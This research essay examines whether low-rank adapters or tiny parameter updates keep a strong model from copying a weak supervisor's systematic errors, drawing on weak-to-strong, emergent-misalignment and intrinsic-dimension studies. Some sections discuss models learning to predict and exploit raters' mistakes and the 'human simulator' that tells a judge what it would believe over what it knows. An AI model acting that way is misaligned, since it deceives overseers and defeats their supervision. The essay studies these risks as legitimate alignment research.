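Suppose again that a weak supervisor judges 10,000 answers and gets 3,000 wrong. If the mistakes are random, the student needs about 8,800 bits to record which labels are wrong. Now suppose the supervisor judges short answers perfectly but rejects every answer above a certain length, including 3,000 good ones. The student then needs only about 34 bits: 20 to pick length out of a million features that a language model might represent, 1 to record whether length counts for or against an answer, and about 13 to place the cut-off among the 10,000 answers.

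| | Random errors | Errors from the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to reproduce 3,000 mistakes in 10,000 labels | 8,800 | 34 |
| Bits to reproduce 30,000 mistakes in 100,000 labels | 88,000 | 38 |
| Extra mistakes on 10,000 new answers, once learned | About 0 | About 3,000 |
| Best guess at the supervisor's label for a new answer | The true label, which matches 70% of the time | "Incorrect" if long, otherwise the true label, which always matches |

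An adapter limited to 1,000 bits could reproduce less than a quarter of the random mistakes, according to the standard formula for lossy compression. The length rule takes only 34 bits, so it would fit easily. Real adapters are much larger, and a limit tight enough to exclude the rule would probably also keep the adapter from learning the task.

A rank-1 adapter could encode the rule with its two matrices. Its A matrix is a single row, which can pick out the direction in which the model represents length. Its B matrix can push the output towards "incorrect" whenever that direction is active. Suppose the base model gives good answers a score of +2 and bad ones −2, and accepts any answer with a positive score. If the adapter subtracts 1 from the score of long answers, a good long answer still passes with +1. If the adapter subtracts 3, the same answer gets −1 and fails. Both adapters have rank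 1 and differ only in the size of the update, which rank doesn't limit.

The count of 34 bits applies when the base model already represents length. A real supervisor's mistakes may depend on hundreds of features, or on features that the student would have to learn from scratch, and the rule would then take more bits to encode. The number of bits would still depend on how complicated the rule is, not on how many labels it gets wrong.

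### The student removed the random errors and kept the others

Burns and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in a deliberately simple setting. They ran SciQ, a set of science questions, through a middle-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded the model's activations. They then trained linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of those activations, as supervisors and students. Each supervisor used only the first k features, and each student used more, so the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra features a weight of zero. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples with true labels, then used them to label another 13,000 for the students.

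The students barely improved on their supervisors. On new questions, they agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned many of the supervisors' mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attributed to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

For comparison, other students trained on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. These students were much more accurate than their training labels. Agreement with the labels also differs when the errors are random. For example, a student that answers 85% of new questions correctly would agree with 70%-accurate labels only 64% of the time.

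The most informative case combines systematic and random errors. Burns and colleagues took the answers of a supervisor with 300 features and flipped some of them at random. A student with all the features, trained on these answers, was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the added noise but had not improved on the supervisor's original accuracy.

A result like this can produce a respectable PGR. Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of questions, and random flips reduce the accuracy of its labels to 68%. If the student gets back to 80% and its ceiling is 90%, its PGR measured from the noisy labels is 12/22, or 0.55, even though it hasn't corrected any of the supervisor's own mistakes on net.

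These students were already tightly restricted because the language model stayed frozen and each probe had only one weight per feature. They did not learn random errors, as the capacity argument predicts, but they did learn the supervisor's errors. A supervisor with 300 features takes at most 4,800 bits to describe at 16 bits per weight, however many questions it gets wrong.

A real weak model's errors seem to be harder to learn than errors that depend on prompt length, but easier than random errors. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, students began to learn a weak model's errors later in training than the prompt-length errors, and often never learned the random ones.

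The confidence loss, which had worked well against a weak model's errors, also failed when the weak labels were easy enough to copy. When the prompt contained the weak label, students trained with that loss had an average PGR of 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

### A supervisor trained on an unrepresentative sample

Supervisors can pick up systematic errors from their own training data. A model that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may rely on the background and call a cow on sand a camel. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when a student can overcome such mistakes.

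In their model, most examples are typical, but a minority, such as cows in deserts, are not. The supervisor learns from a labelled set with minority fraction η_ℓ, then labels a second set, with minority fraction η_u, for the student. Both models can represent the truth. The supervisor's features mix up animal and background more than the student's do, so the supervisor needs more data to separate them.

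If the two fractions are equal, a student with enough weak labels always beats its supervisor, and it gains more when the two models represent the background differently. If the fractions differ, the gain tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. For example, if 5% of the supervisor's training photographs were unusual, the squared difference is only 0.0025 when 10% of the student's are unusual, but about 0.20 when 50% are. If the difference is large enough, the student may fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels.

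Liu and colleagues found support for the theory in synthetic tests and on image datasets built around misleading backgrounds and similar cues. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they partly remedied the problem by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This brought substantial gains when the two fractions were far apart, and it didn't require anyone to identify the unusual examples.

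The theory treats fine-tuning as linear regression on fixed features and doesn't limit the rank of an update, but there is little reason to expect a lower rank to keep the student from learning the supervisor's errors. A student that represents the background can copy the supervisor's reliance on it with an update in very few directions.

### Bad financial advice through a single rank-1 adapter

Research on emergent misalignment provides some of the clearest evidence that a tiny adapter can learn something systematic. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful example, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to questions on other subjects. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter.

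In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They tested the model by asking it eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another language model scored the replies. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

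Misaligned replies became much more common once the adapter trained on the risky answers. When training switched to the control, safe answers to the same questions, the rate fell sharply within 40 examples. A rank-32 adapter applied throughout the model gave similar results.

The fast recovery was largely an effect of length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues matched their lengths. Before matching, the recovered model had also resisted a second round of risky training, but with matched lengths, the second round made it misaligned again. The researchers conclude that the phenomenon is more fragile than earlier work suggested. The same problem could arise in weak supervision, since a superficial difference between training examples can change what a model learns from them.

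The adapter could not have memorised the advice. Even on one of this model's largest matrices, at 5,120 by 13,824, a rank-1 adapter has only 18,944 parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 38,000 bits, or roughly 6 bits for each risky answer. That is far too little to store the wording of the answers but plenty to store a general tendency to give harmful advice. Despite its size, the adapter could make a large change because Rao and colleagues multiplied its output by 256.

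A higher rank can still strengthen the effect. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examines a model's bias towards harmless tasks when it predicts the user's side of a conversation. In Qwen2.5-14B, rank-1 adapters trained on bad sports or financial advice removed about half of this bias, and rank-32 adapters removed far more. The training data contained nothing about users' preferences.

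These experiments show what a small adapter can learn, but not how easily it would learn a supervisor's mistakes from mixed labels. The risky answers were all bad in much the same way, whereas most of a weak supervisor's labels are correct. A student might pick up the tendency more slowly, or not at all, if 70% of the advice were good.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models and tested them on 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The closer a prompt was to the training data in the base model's activations, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

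This makes emergent misalignment easier to understand, but it is a problem for a student with a weak supervisor. The student's new questions are usually of the same kind as its training questions, where a learned tendency would be strongest.

### Does a low rank favour the broader change?

A small adapter may even learn a broad tendency that a fully fine-tuned model does not. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using either rank-32 adapters or full fine-tuning. On unrelated questions, 3.4% of the adapted model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. In a separate pair of adapter runs with the model's usual chat format, the rate was 2.1% after insecure code and 0.1% after secure code. The misalignment therefore came from the insecure examples,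 not from fine-tuning on code in general.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to capacity. The insecure examples contain many specific flaws, such as overly broad file permissions. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the flaws themselves. An adapter has less, and a general inclination to cause harm takes little capacity to learn and makes all of the flaws more likely. The same explanation would fit the finding by Feng and colleagues that low-rank students picked up more of a teacher's hidden preference.

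The adapters had half the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so larger steps can't explain why they changed the model's general behaviour more. But the researchers did not find a general advantage for full fine-tuning. After training on openly bad medical advice, about 19% of the fully fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. The researchers also measured whether training moved the model towards a direction associated with misalignment. On their original questions, rank-1 adapters moved it towards that direction and full fine-tuning moved it away. On a second set of questions, every version of the instruction-tuned model moved away, and the fully fine-tuned version moved furthest.

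Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested a similar explanation across 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each. If the explanation was right, adapters with the lowest ranks would learn too little to matter, those with intermediate ranks would learn the broad tendency, and those with high ranks would learn the specific skill. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, while the adapters got steadily better at predicting new insecure code as the rank rose. But only about 2% of answers were misaligned, most of those came from two questions, and some misalignment remained at the highest ranks. Cundy also used a compressed version of the model for ranks above 192, so those results are harder to compare with the rest.

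A KL penalty confined the change better. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to give bad advice on one subject without becoming broadly misaligned, but that ordinary training favours the broad solution, which has a lower loss and withstands perturbations better. The researchers added the penalty to obtain the narrow solution. It may not prevent a model from learning a weak supervisor's mistakes, however, because those lie within the trained subject itself.

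Researchers could test the capacity explanation on a supervisor's errors by labeling good long answers "incorrect" and training students at several ranks and with full fine-tuning. They would then compare the students' accuracy on new long answers at points in training where all the students did equally well on short ones. If the explanation is right, the low-rank students should reject more of the good long answers.

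### The best prediction of a human rater includes the rater's mistakes

Before these experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, the best explanation of what raters approve of also predicts their errors. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters. That conclusion needs further assumptions about what such an AI would do, but the claim about prediction applies to any student with a weak supervisor.

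Burns and colleagues connect their experiments to a similar worry in Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a theoretical problem introduced by Christiano and colleagues. Suppose a model can tell that an answer relies on a forged study, but a human judge would believe the study. If the model is trained on human judgements, it might learn to report what it knows and call the answer incorrect. Or it might become a "human simulator" that predicts what the judge would say, and so call the answer correct. The two models behave identically on every example where the judge is right, so those examples can't teach the model which to become, and any example that fooled the judge would favour the simulator.

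If the labels don't determine whether the model learns to report the truth or to simulate a person, the outcome may depend on which is easier to learn. To report the truth, the model has to translate its knowledge into the terms of the question, which could get harder as its knowledge moves further from ours. Simulating a person requires a good model of human judgement, which pretraining on human writing helps to provide. A low-rank adapter would presumably be more likely to learn whichever needs the smaller change to the base model, and that could be simulating a person.

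The usual reply is that pretraining also makes correct answers easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should have some idea whether the code does what the user wanted. The supervisor would only have to draw out that knowledge. Burns and colleagues also point out that this may be artificially easy in today's experiments, because pretraining data contains many examples of people doing these tasks well but may contain no examples of superhuman performance.

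In the example with the length rule, each label supplies about 0.88 bits of evidence for the rule over the truth. Even if pretraining made the truth 2¹⁰⁰ times more probable than the rule, an ideal Bayesian learner would switch to the rule after about 115 labels. Neural networks aren't ideal Bayesian learners, and a short training run may end before they find the rule. But the calculation suggests that a head start from pretraining protects the student only for a while if the rule is simple and explains many mistakes.

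A 2025 essay about the experiments by Burns and colleagues compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, so they learn the corrected text. The essay expects this correction to fail once the student is strong enough to model its teacher's errors. However, imitating the teacher may take far more ability than the teacher has, just as emulating an old games console takes a more powerful computer.

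The essay suggests limiting the total influence of the weak labels by making each new label count for less than the one before. In the Bayesian example, labels that could never supply more than 50 bits of evidence would not overcome a head start of 100 bits. Low rank limits how much the student can store, but leaves every label with its full influence on training.

### Do weak-to-strong results count against Yudkowsky?

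*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between an AI pessimist and an AI optimist, raises an objection based on random label noise. Networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when trained on 20 noisy labels for every correct one. If biased ratings are just another kind of noise, they should cause a small loss of performance rather than a catastrophe.

That result depends on the correct label being the most common one. If the 20 noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two, and the one clean label gives the correct digit a third. Even the asymmetric noise in the experiments on mislabelled text left the correct label in the majority. With the length rule, every good long answer is labelled "incorrect", so the correct label never appears for those answers, and robustness to noise gives no reason to expect a student to recover it.

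Weak-to-strong experiments are better evidence because the errors come from a real model. People who think these experiments count against Yudkowsky point out that students nearly always outperformed their supervisors and that larger students copied fewer errors. They argue that if predictable mistakes were as easy to learn as his argument implies, stronger students should have copied more of them.

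Defenders of the argument point to the mistakes that remain. In the plots by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor appears to be right on roughly 60% of questions, and a middle-sized student appears to agree with it on about 90% of those and 70% of the rest. On these figures, only the student is wrong on 6% of all questions and both models are wrong on 28%, so shared errors make up more than four-fifths of the student's mistakes. The two models may have made some of these errors independently. But on yes-or-no questions, a student that guessed at random would share only half of its supervisor's mistakes, so 70% strongly suggests copying.

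The experiments count against the view that a capable student will quickly learn every regular mistake its supervisor makes, but they don't refute the claim that training rewards it for doing so. Burns and colleagues themselves expect that a student with unlimited weak labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly. Their students may have avoided this because they knew the tasks well, trained briefly and were poor at modelling a smaller network. None of these factors depends on a low-rank update, and the last would disappear if the supervisor's mistakes were easier to model.

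## Could a far smaller update draw out knowledge without copying errors?

A far smaller update might do this if the supervisor's errors are random. Training a few hundred numbers, or only 13 in one study, can bring out much of what a large language model already knows. An update that small can't store many unrelated mistakes, but it could still pick up systematic errors that follow a simple rule. The main language-model studies at this scale trained on correct answers or correct rewards. In the closest experiment with wrong labels, which used image classifiers, the tiny update did much better than full training.

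### How small would the update have to be?

In the running example, a list of 3,000 random mistakes among 10,000 labels takes about 8,800 bits to store. Fewer than 550 numbers of 16 bits each can't hold that list, however long training lasts. At 2 bits per parameter, a more realistic rate for adapters, an adapter with fewer than about 4,400 parameters couldn't hold it. A rank-1 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix already has 8,192 parameters, so ordinary low-rank adapters on a model of that width can't be made small enough for this limit to keep them from storing the whole list.

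Training along random directions can. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, froze a network at its starting weights θ₀ and trained only a short list of d numbers, z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

P is a fixed random matrix with one row for each weight in the network and one column for each of the d trained numbers in z. Changing one entry of z therefore moves all the weights in a fixed random direction. The researchers raised d until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training, and called that value of d the task's intrinsic dimension.

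Their toy example shows why a few random directions can be enough. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, and the only requirement is that each group adds up to a given total. That makes ten conditions on 1,000 weights, and some combination of ten random directions will almost always satisfy them all.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with almost a million weights needed only 750 trained numbers to learn the task. When the labels of all 50,000 training images were shuffled, the network could fit them only by memorising, and it needed 190,000 trained numbers to get 90% of them right, or 3.8 per label. With 5,000 shuffled images, it needed 18 per label.

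Li, Farkhoor and colleagues trained networks from random weights, with separate runs for true and shuffled labels. Their results suggest that an update of a few thousand numbers could let a network learn to read digits while memorising very few random labels, but they never trained on a mixture of true and shuffled labels. A strong student already knows much of the task, so it should need a smaller update to learn the rest.

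### Larger pretrained models need fewer trained numbers

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how far pretraining lowers intrinsic dimension. They fine-tuned language models along random directions, with one of the trained numbers per layer setting how strongly that layer changed. They used two tasks. MRPC involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and has about 3,700 training examples. QQP involves the same judgment for pairs of questions and has about 363,000. The table shows how many trained numbers each model needed to reach 90% of its fully fine-tuned score.

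| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Across a wider set of pretrained models, those with more parameters generally needed fewer trained numbers. The count also fell steadily as the researchers pretrained their own RoBERTa-Base model. They interpret this count as the length of the description a model needs to do a new task, which gets shorter as the model learns more about language.

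The 90% threshold is lenient. If full fine-tuning scores 90% on MRPC, a score of 81% meets the threshold, and a model that always answers "same meaning" would get about 67%. Training the 207 numbers may therefore have recovered only about 60% of full fine-tuning's gain over that model.

The 2025 study *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses a stricter measure, the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap, while recovering 95% required training thousands to tens of thousands.

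That range overlaps with the sizes at which the list of mistakes begins to fit. At 2 bits per parameter, 100 parameters would hold about 2% of the list's 8,800 bits, and 10,000 parameters would hold all of them. Developers who relied only on small size to keep out random errors might have to give up a good part of the improvement.

More weak labels would help, because the number of random mistakes grows with the number of labels, while the number of parameters needed to bring out the student's knowledge presumably stays about the same. By this arithmetic, even the rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B would become too small to store all the random errors at about 7 million yes-or-no labels. Most weak-to-strong experiments use far fewer.

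### Thirteen parameters

The smallest updates come from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds on an earlier one called LoRA-XS, which finds the strongest directions of each weight matrix, freezes them, and trains only a small matrix that recombines them. At rank 1, LoRA-XS has one parameter per weight matrix. TinyLoRA replaces the small trained matrix with a mixture of fixed random ones:

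W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the strongest directions of W and their strengths, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the mixing weights v, which several matrices can share. Morris and colleagues kept two directions per matrix in their main experiments. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices to adapt, so 13 parameters is one for about every 15 matrices. At 16 bits each, the whole update takes 26 bytes.

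The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and chose the best of seven learning rates for each update size. With reinforcement learning, the model scored 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with 120, up from 76% before training. With supervised training on written solutions, it scored 83% and 84% at the same sizes. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning.

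The 15-point gain may be too high. For their results on harder problems, Morris and colleagues took the untrained scores from another study, in which this model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and the 3-billion-parameter version scored 76.0%. If 88.2% is right, training 13 parameters added only about 3 points. The results on harder mathematics are more convincing. The last column is the average over six tests, including GSM8K.

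| Trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | Six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

On the six tests, training 13 parameters recovered about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 recovered 87%. The 3-billion-parameter model recovered less than a third of its gain with 16 parameters, consistent with the earlier finding that larger models need fewer parameters. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

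They explain the failure of supervised training by the amount of irrelevant detail in a written solution. Training doesn't separate the words that matter for getting the answer right from the rest, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method. A one-word verdict has no such detail. Aghajanyan and colleagues also used supervised training, but on yes-or-no labels, and adjusting only a few hundred numbers worked well. A weak supervisor's verdicts may therefore suit a tiny update much better than its written answers.

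### Rewards supply about one bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning works with so few parameters partly because it gives the model so little to store. Thinking Machines derived its estimate of roughly one bit per attempt from the form of the training step. In a policy-gradient method, the kind used in these experiments, each attempt at a problem changes the weights in proportion to

G = S × A

S is the direction that would make the model more likely to repeat the attempt. It depends only on the model and the attempt. A, called the advantage, is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for attempts at the same problem. Only A depends on the scoring, so one attempt can't provide more information about the scorer's standard than A contains. For a yes-or-no reward, that is about one bit, or less if the result is predictable. A model that fails every attempt learns nothing, because A is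 always zero.

Thinking Machines' figure of 320,000 bits for one run comes from about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. A rank-1 adapter can hold far more than that. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger run, used only 5.3 million attempts. The company limits its argument to policy-gradient methods. A method that also trains the model to predict its surroundings could extract far more from each attempt.

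Suppose a weak supervisor, rather than an answer key, scores the attempts. Its scores still contain at most 320,000 bits, counting both right and wrong ones. A rank-1 adapter could absorb them all, so its low rank would not keep the errors out. A 13-parameter update holds only 208 bits, so it couldn't absorb them all.

Storage may matter less here than in supervised training, though, because the model rarely produces the same attempt twice. Suppose the supervisor gets 30% of its scores wrong at random. It then approves 70% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones, so correct attempts still score higher on average. The gap in average score shrinks from 1 to 0.4, which slows learning but doesn't change what the model learns, whatever the size of the update.

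Morris and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning suits small updates because features related to reward add up over many attempts, while unrelated ones cancel out. But a feature that the supervisor rewards by mistake is also related to reward, so it would add up too. For example, if the supervisor prefers long answers, it rewards the model for writing more in every batch of attempts.

One recent result seems to favour low ranks in reinforcement learning. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B performed about equally well across low ranks on hard mathematics problems, got worse at rank 64 and collapsed at rank 128 and above. But the sweep used one random seed and the same training protocol for every rank. Thinking Machines trained the base version of the same model on similar problems, picked the best learning rate for each rank, and found almost identical progress at all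 of them. The collapse therefore probably had more to do with training settings than with capacity.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes copying the effect of reinforcement learning from one model to another. A rank-32 adapter on the attention matrices learned to match the trained model's word probabilities on 100 problems, and then equalled its accuracy on two mathematics tests. This held for all four pairs of models. The adapters had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base models, far more than TinyLoRA, but they needed remarkably few problems. If a flawed judge had trained the first model, 100 problems might be enough to pass on the flaw too.

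### Tiny updates trained on wrong labels

*Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2021) tested very small updates on CIFAR-10 photographs, with random labels on 70%, 80% or 90% of the training images. The researchers first trained the whole network as usual, saving the weights at regular intervals. They then found the few directions that best account for how the weights moved, returned to the starting weights, and trained again along those directions only. The table compares test accuracy at the end of training, and also gives the highest accuracy that ordinary training reached at any point.

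| Images given random labels | Ordinary training, end | Ordinary training, best | 20 directions, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49.0% | 73.4% | 77.0% |
| 80% | 38.6% | 63.6% | 68.6% |
| 90% | 24.8% | 49.3% | 50.5% |

This is stronger evidence for restricting the update than most of the adapter experiments provide. Training along 20 directions beat the best point reached during ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched it.

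Some of the advantage may be unrelated to wrong labels. On correct labels, a small network trained along 15 directions scored 85.2%, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training. Li, Tan and colleagues suggest that the method smooths out noise in the training steps. The directions also came from a full training run, presumably on the same wrong labels, so they may carry information about those labels that isn't counted in the 20 numbers.

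The errors were the easiest kind to filter out because they were random and the true label remained the most common one in each class, even at 90% noise. The networks also had no pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether a tiny update preserves a model's existing knowledge.

*Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence on this question from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text from the web. Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains only a few artificial words that accompany the name of each class. Wu and colleagues found it highly robust to wrong labels. They attribute this to CLIP's prior knowledge and to the fixed class names, which weaken the influence of mislabelled images. A different update with equally few parameters might lack the benefit of fixed class names.

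They also tuned CLIP on its own predictions from before tuning, many of them wrong, and its accuracy improved significantly. This is mildly encouraging for weak supervision, because a model's own mistakes are unlikely to be random. But the labels came from the student itself, so it could hardly have learned a new bias from them.

Comparisons of prompt tuning with adapters have had mixed results. *NLPrompt* (2024) cites earlier work in which prompt tuning withstood wrong labels better than adapters did on models like CLIP. On text, Kim and colleagues found that low-rank adapters performed slightly better than prompt tuning, although the adapters had several times as many parameters.

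### A tiny update may still have room for the supervisor's rule

The language-model studies don't show whether a smaller update would avoid copying errors, because their training signal was correct. Aghajanyan and colleagues used the datasets' ordinary labels, Morris and colleagues rewarded only answers that exactly matched the key, and Thinking Machines rewarded correct answers. One could test this by training the same student on the same weak labels with updates of 13, 200, 5,000 and 3 million parameters, to see whether any size eliminates the copied errors while still drawing out the student's knowledge.

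If the supervisor's errors are random, a far smaller update has a fair chance of drawing out knowledge without copying them. By the standard formula for lossy compression, the 208 bits in a 13-parameter update could reproduce only about 5% of the 3,000 random mistakes. But the update could in principle learn an error that follows a simple rule, such as "reject long answers", which takes about 34 bits, or a sixth of the total.

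The rule might even need a smaller update than the task does. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that easier tasks needed fewer trained numbers at every stage of pretraining. For example, telling a positive review from a negative one took fewer than a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. Telling a long answer from a short one is surely easier than judging an answer's chemistry. An update limited to 13 fixed directions might happen to be unable to express the rule well, but it might not express the truth well either.

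A tiny update also seems able to change the length of a model's solutions. Morris and colleagues suggest that their models already had the knowledge to solve the problems and mainly needed a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Because an answer key determined the reward, longer solutions earned more only if they led to more correct answers, whereas a weak judge might reward the length itself.

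Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that makes the difference between the two kinds of error clear. It adds up how much worse the model predicts each training label, just before first training on it, than it predicts new labels at the end:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on label i when the student first sees it, and L is the average loss on new examples after training. Suppose a student already knows the task and expects 30% of the labels to be wrong. If the errors are random, the loss is 0.88 bits per label both before and after training, so EDL is zero and the student has learned nothing that carries over to new examples. If the errors instead come from the supervisor rejecting long answers, the loss is 0.88 bits per label until the student learns this rule, and zero afterwards. A student that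 learns it after 100 labels has an EDL of 88 bits. EDL counts those bits as useful learning because the supervisor labels the new examples too.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models. Bringing out an ability the model already had often took only a few bits from a single example, while teaching a new one took orders of magnitude more. Limiting an update to a size between those amounts would allow it to draw out existing knowledge but not to teach new material. But a strong model can already recognize and prefer long answers, so a supervisor's bias toward them would probably fit within the same limit.
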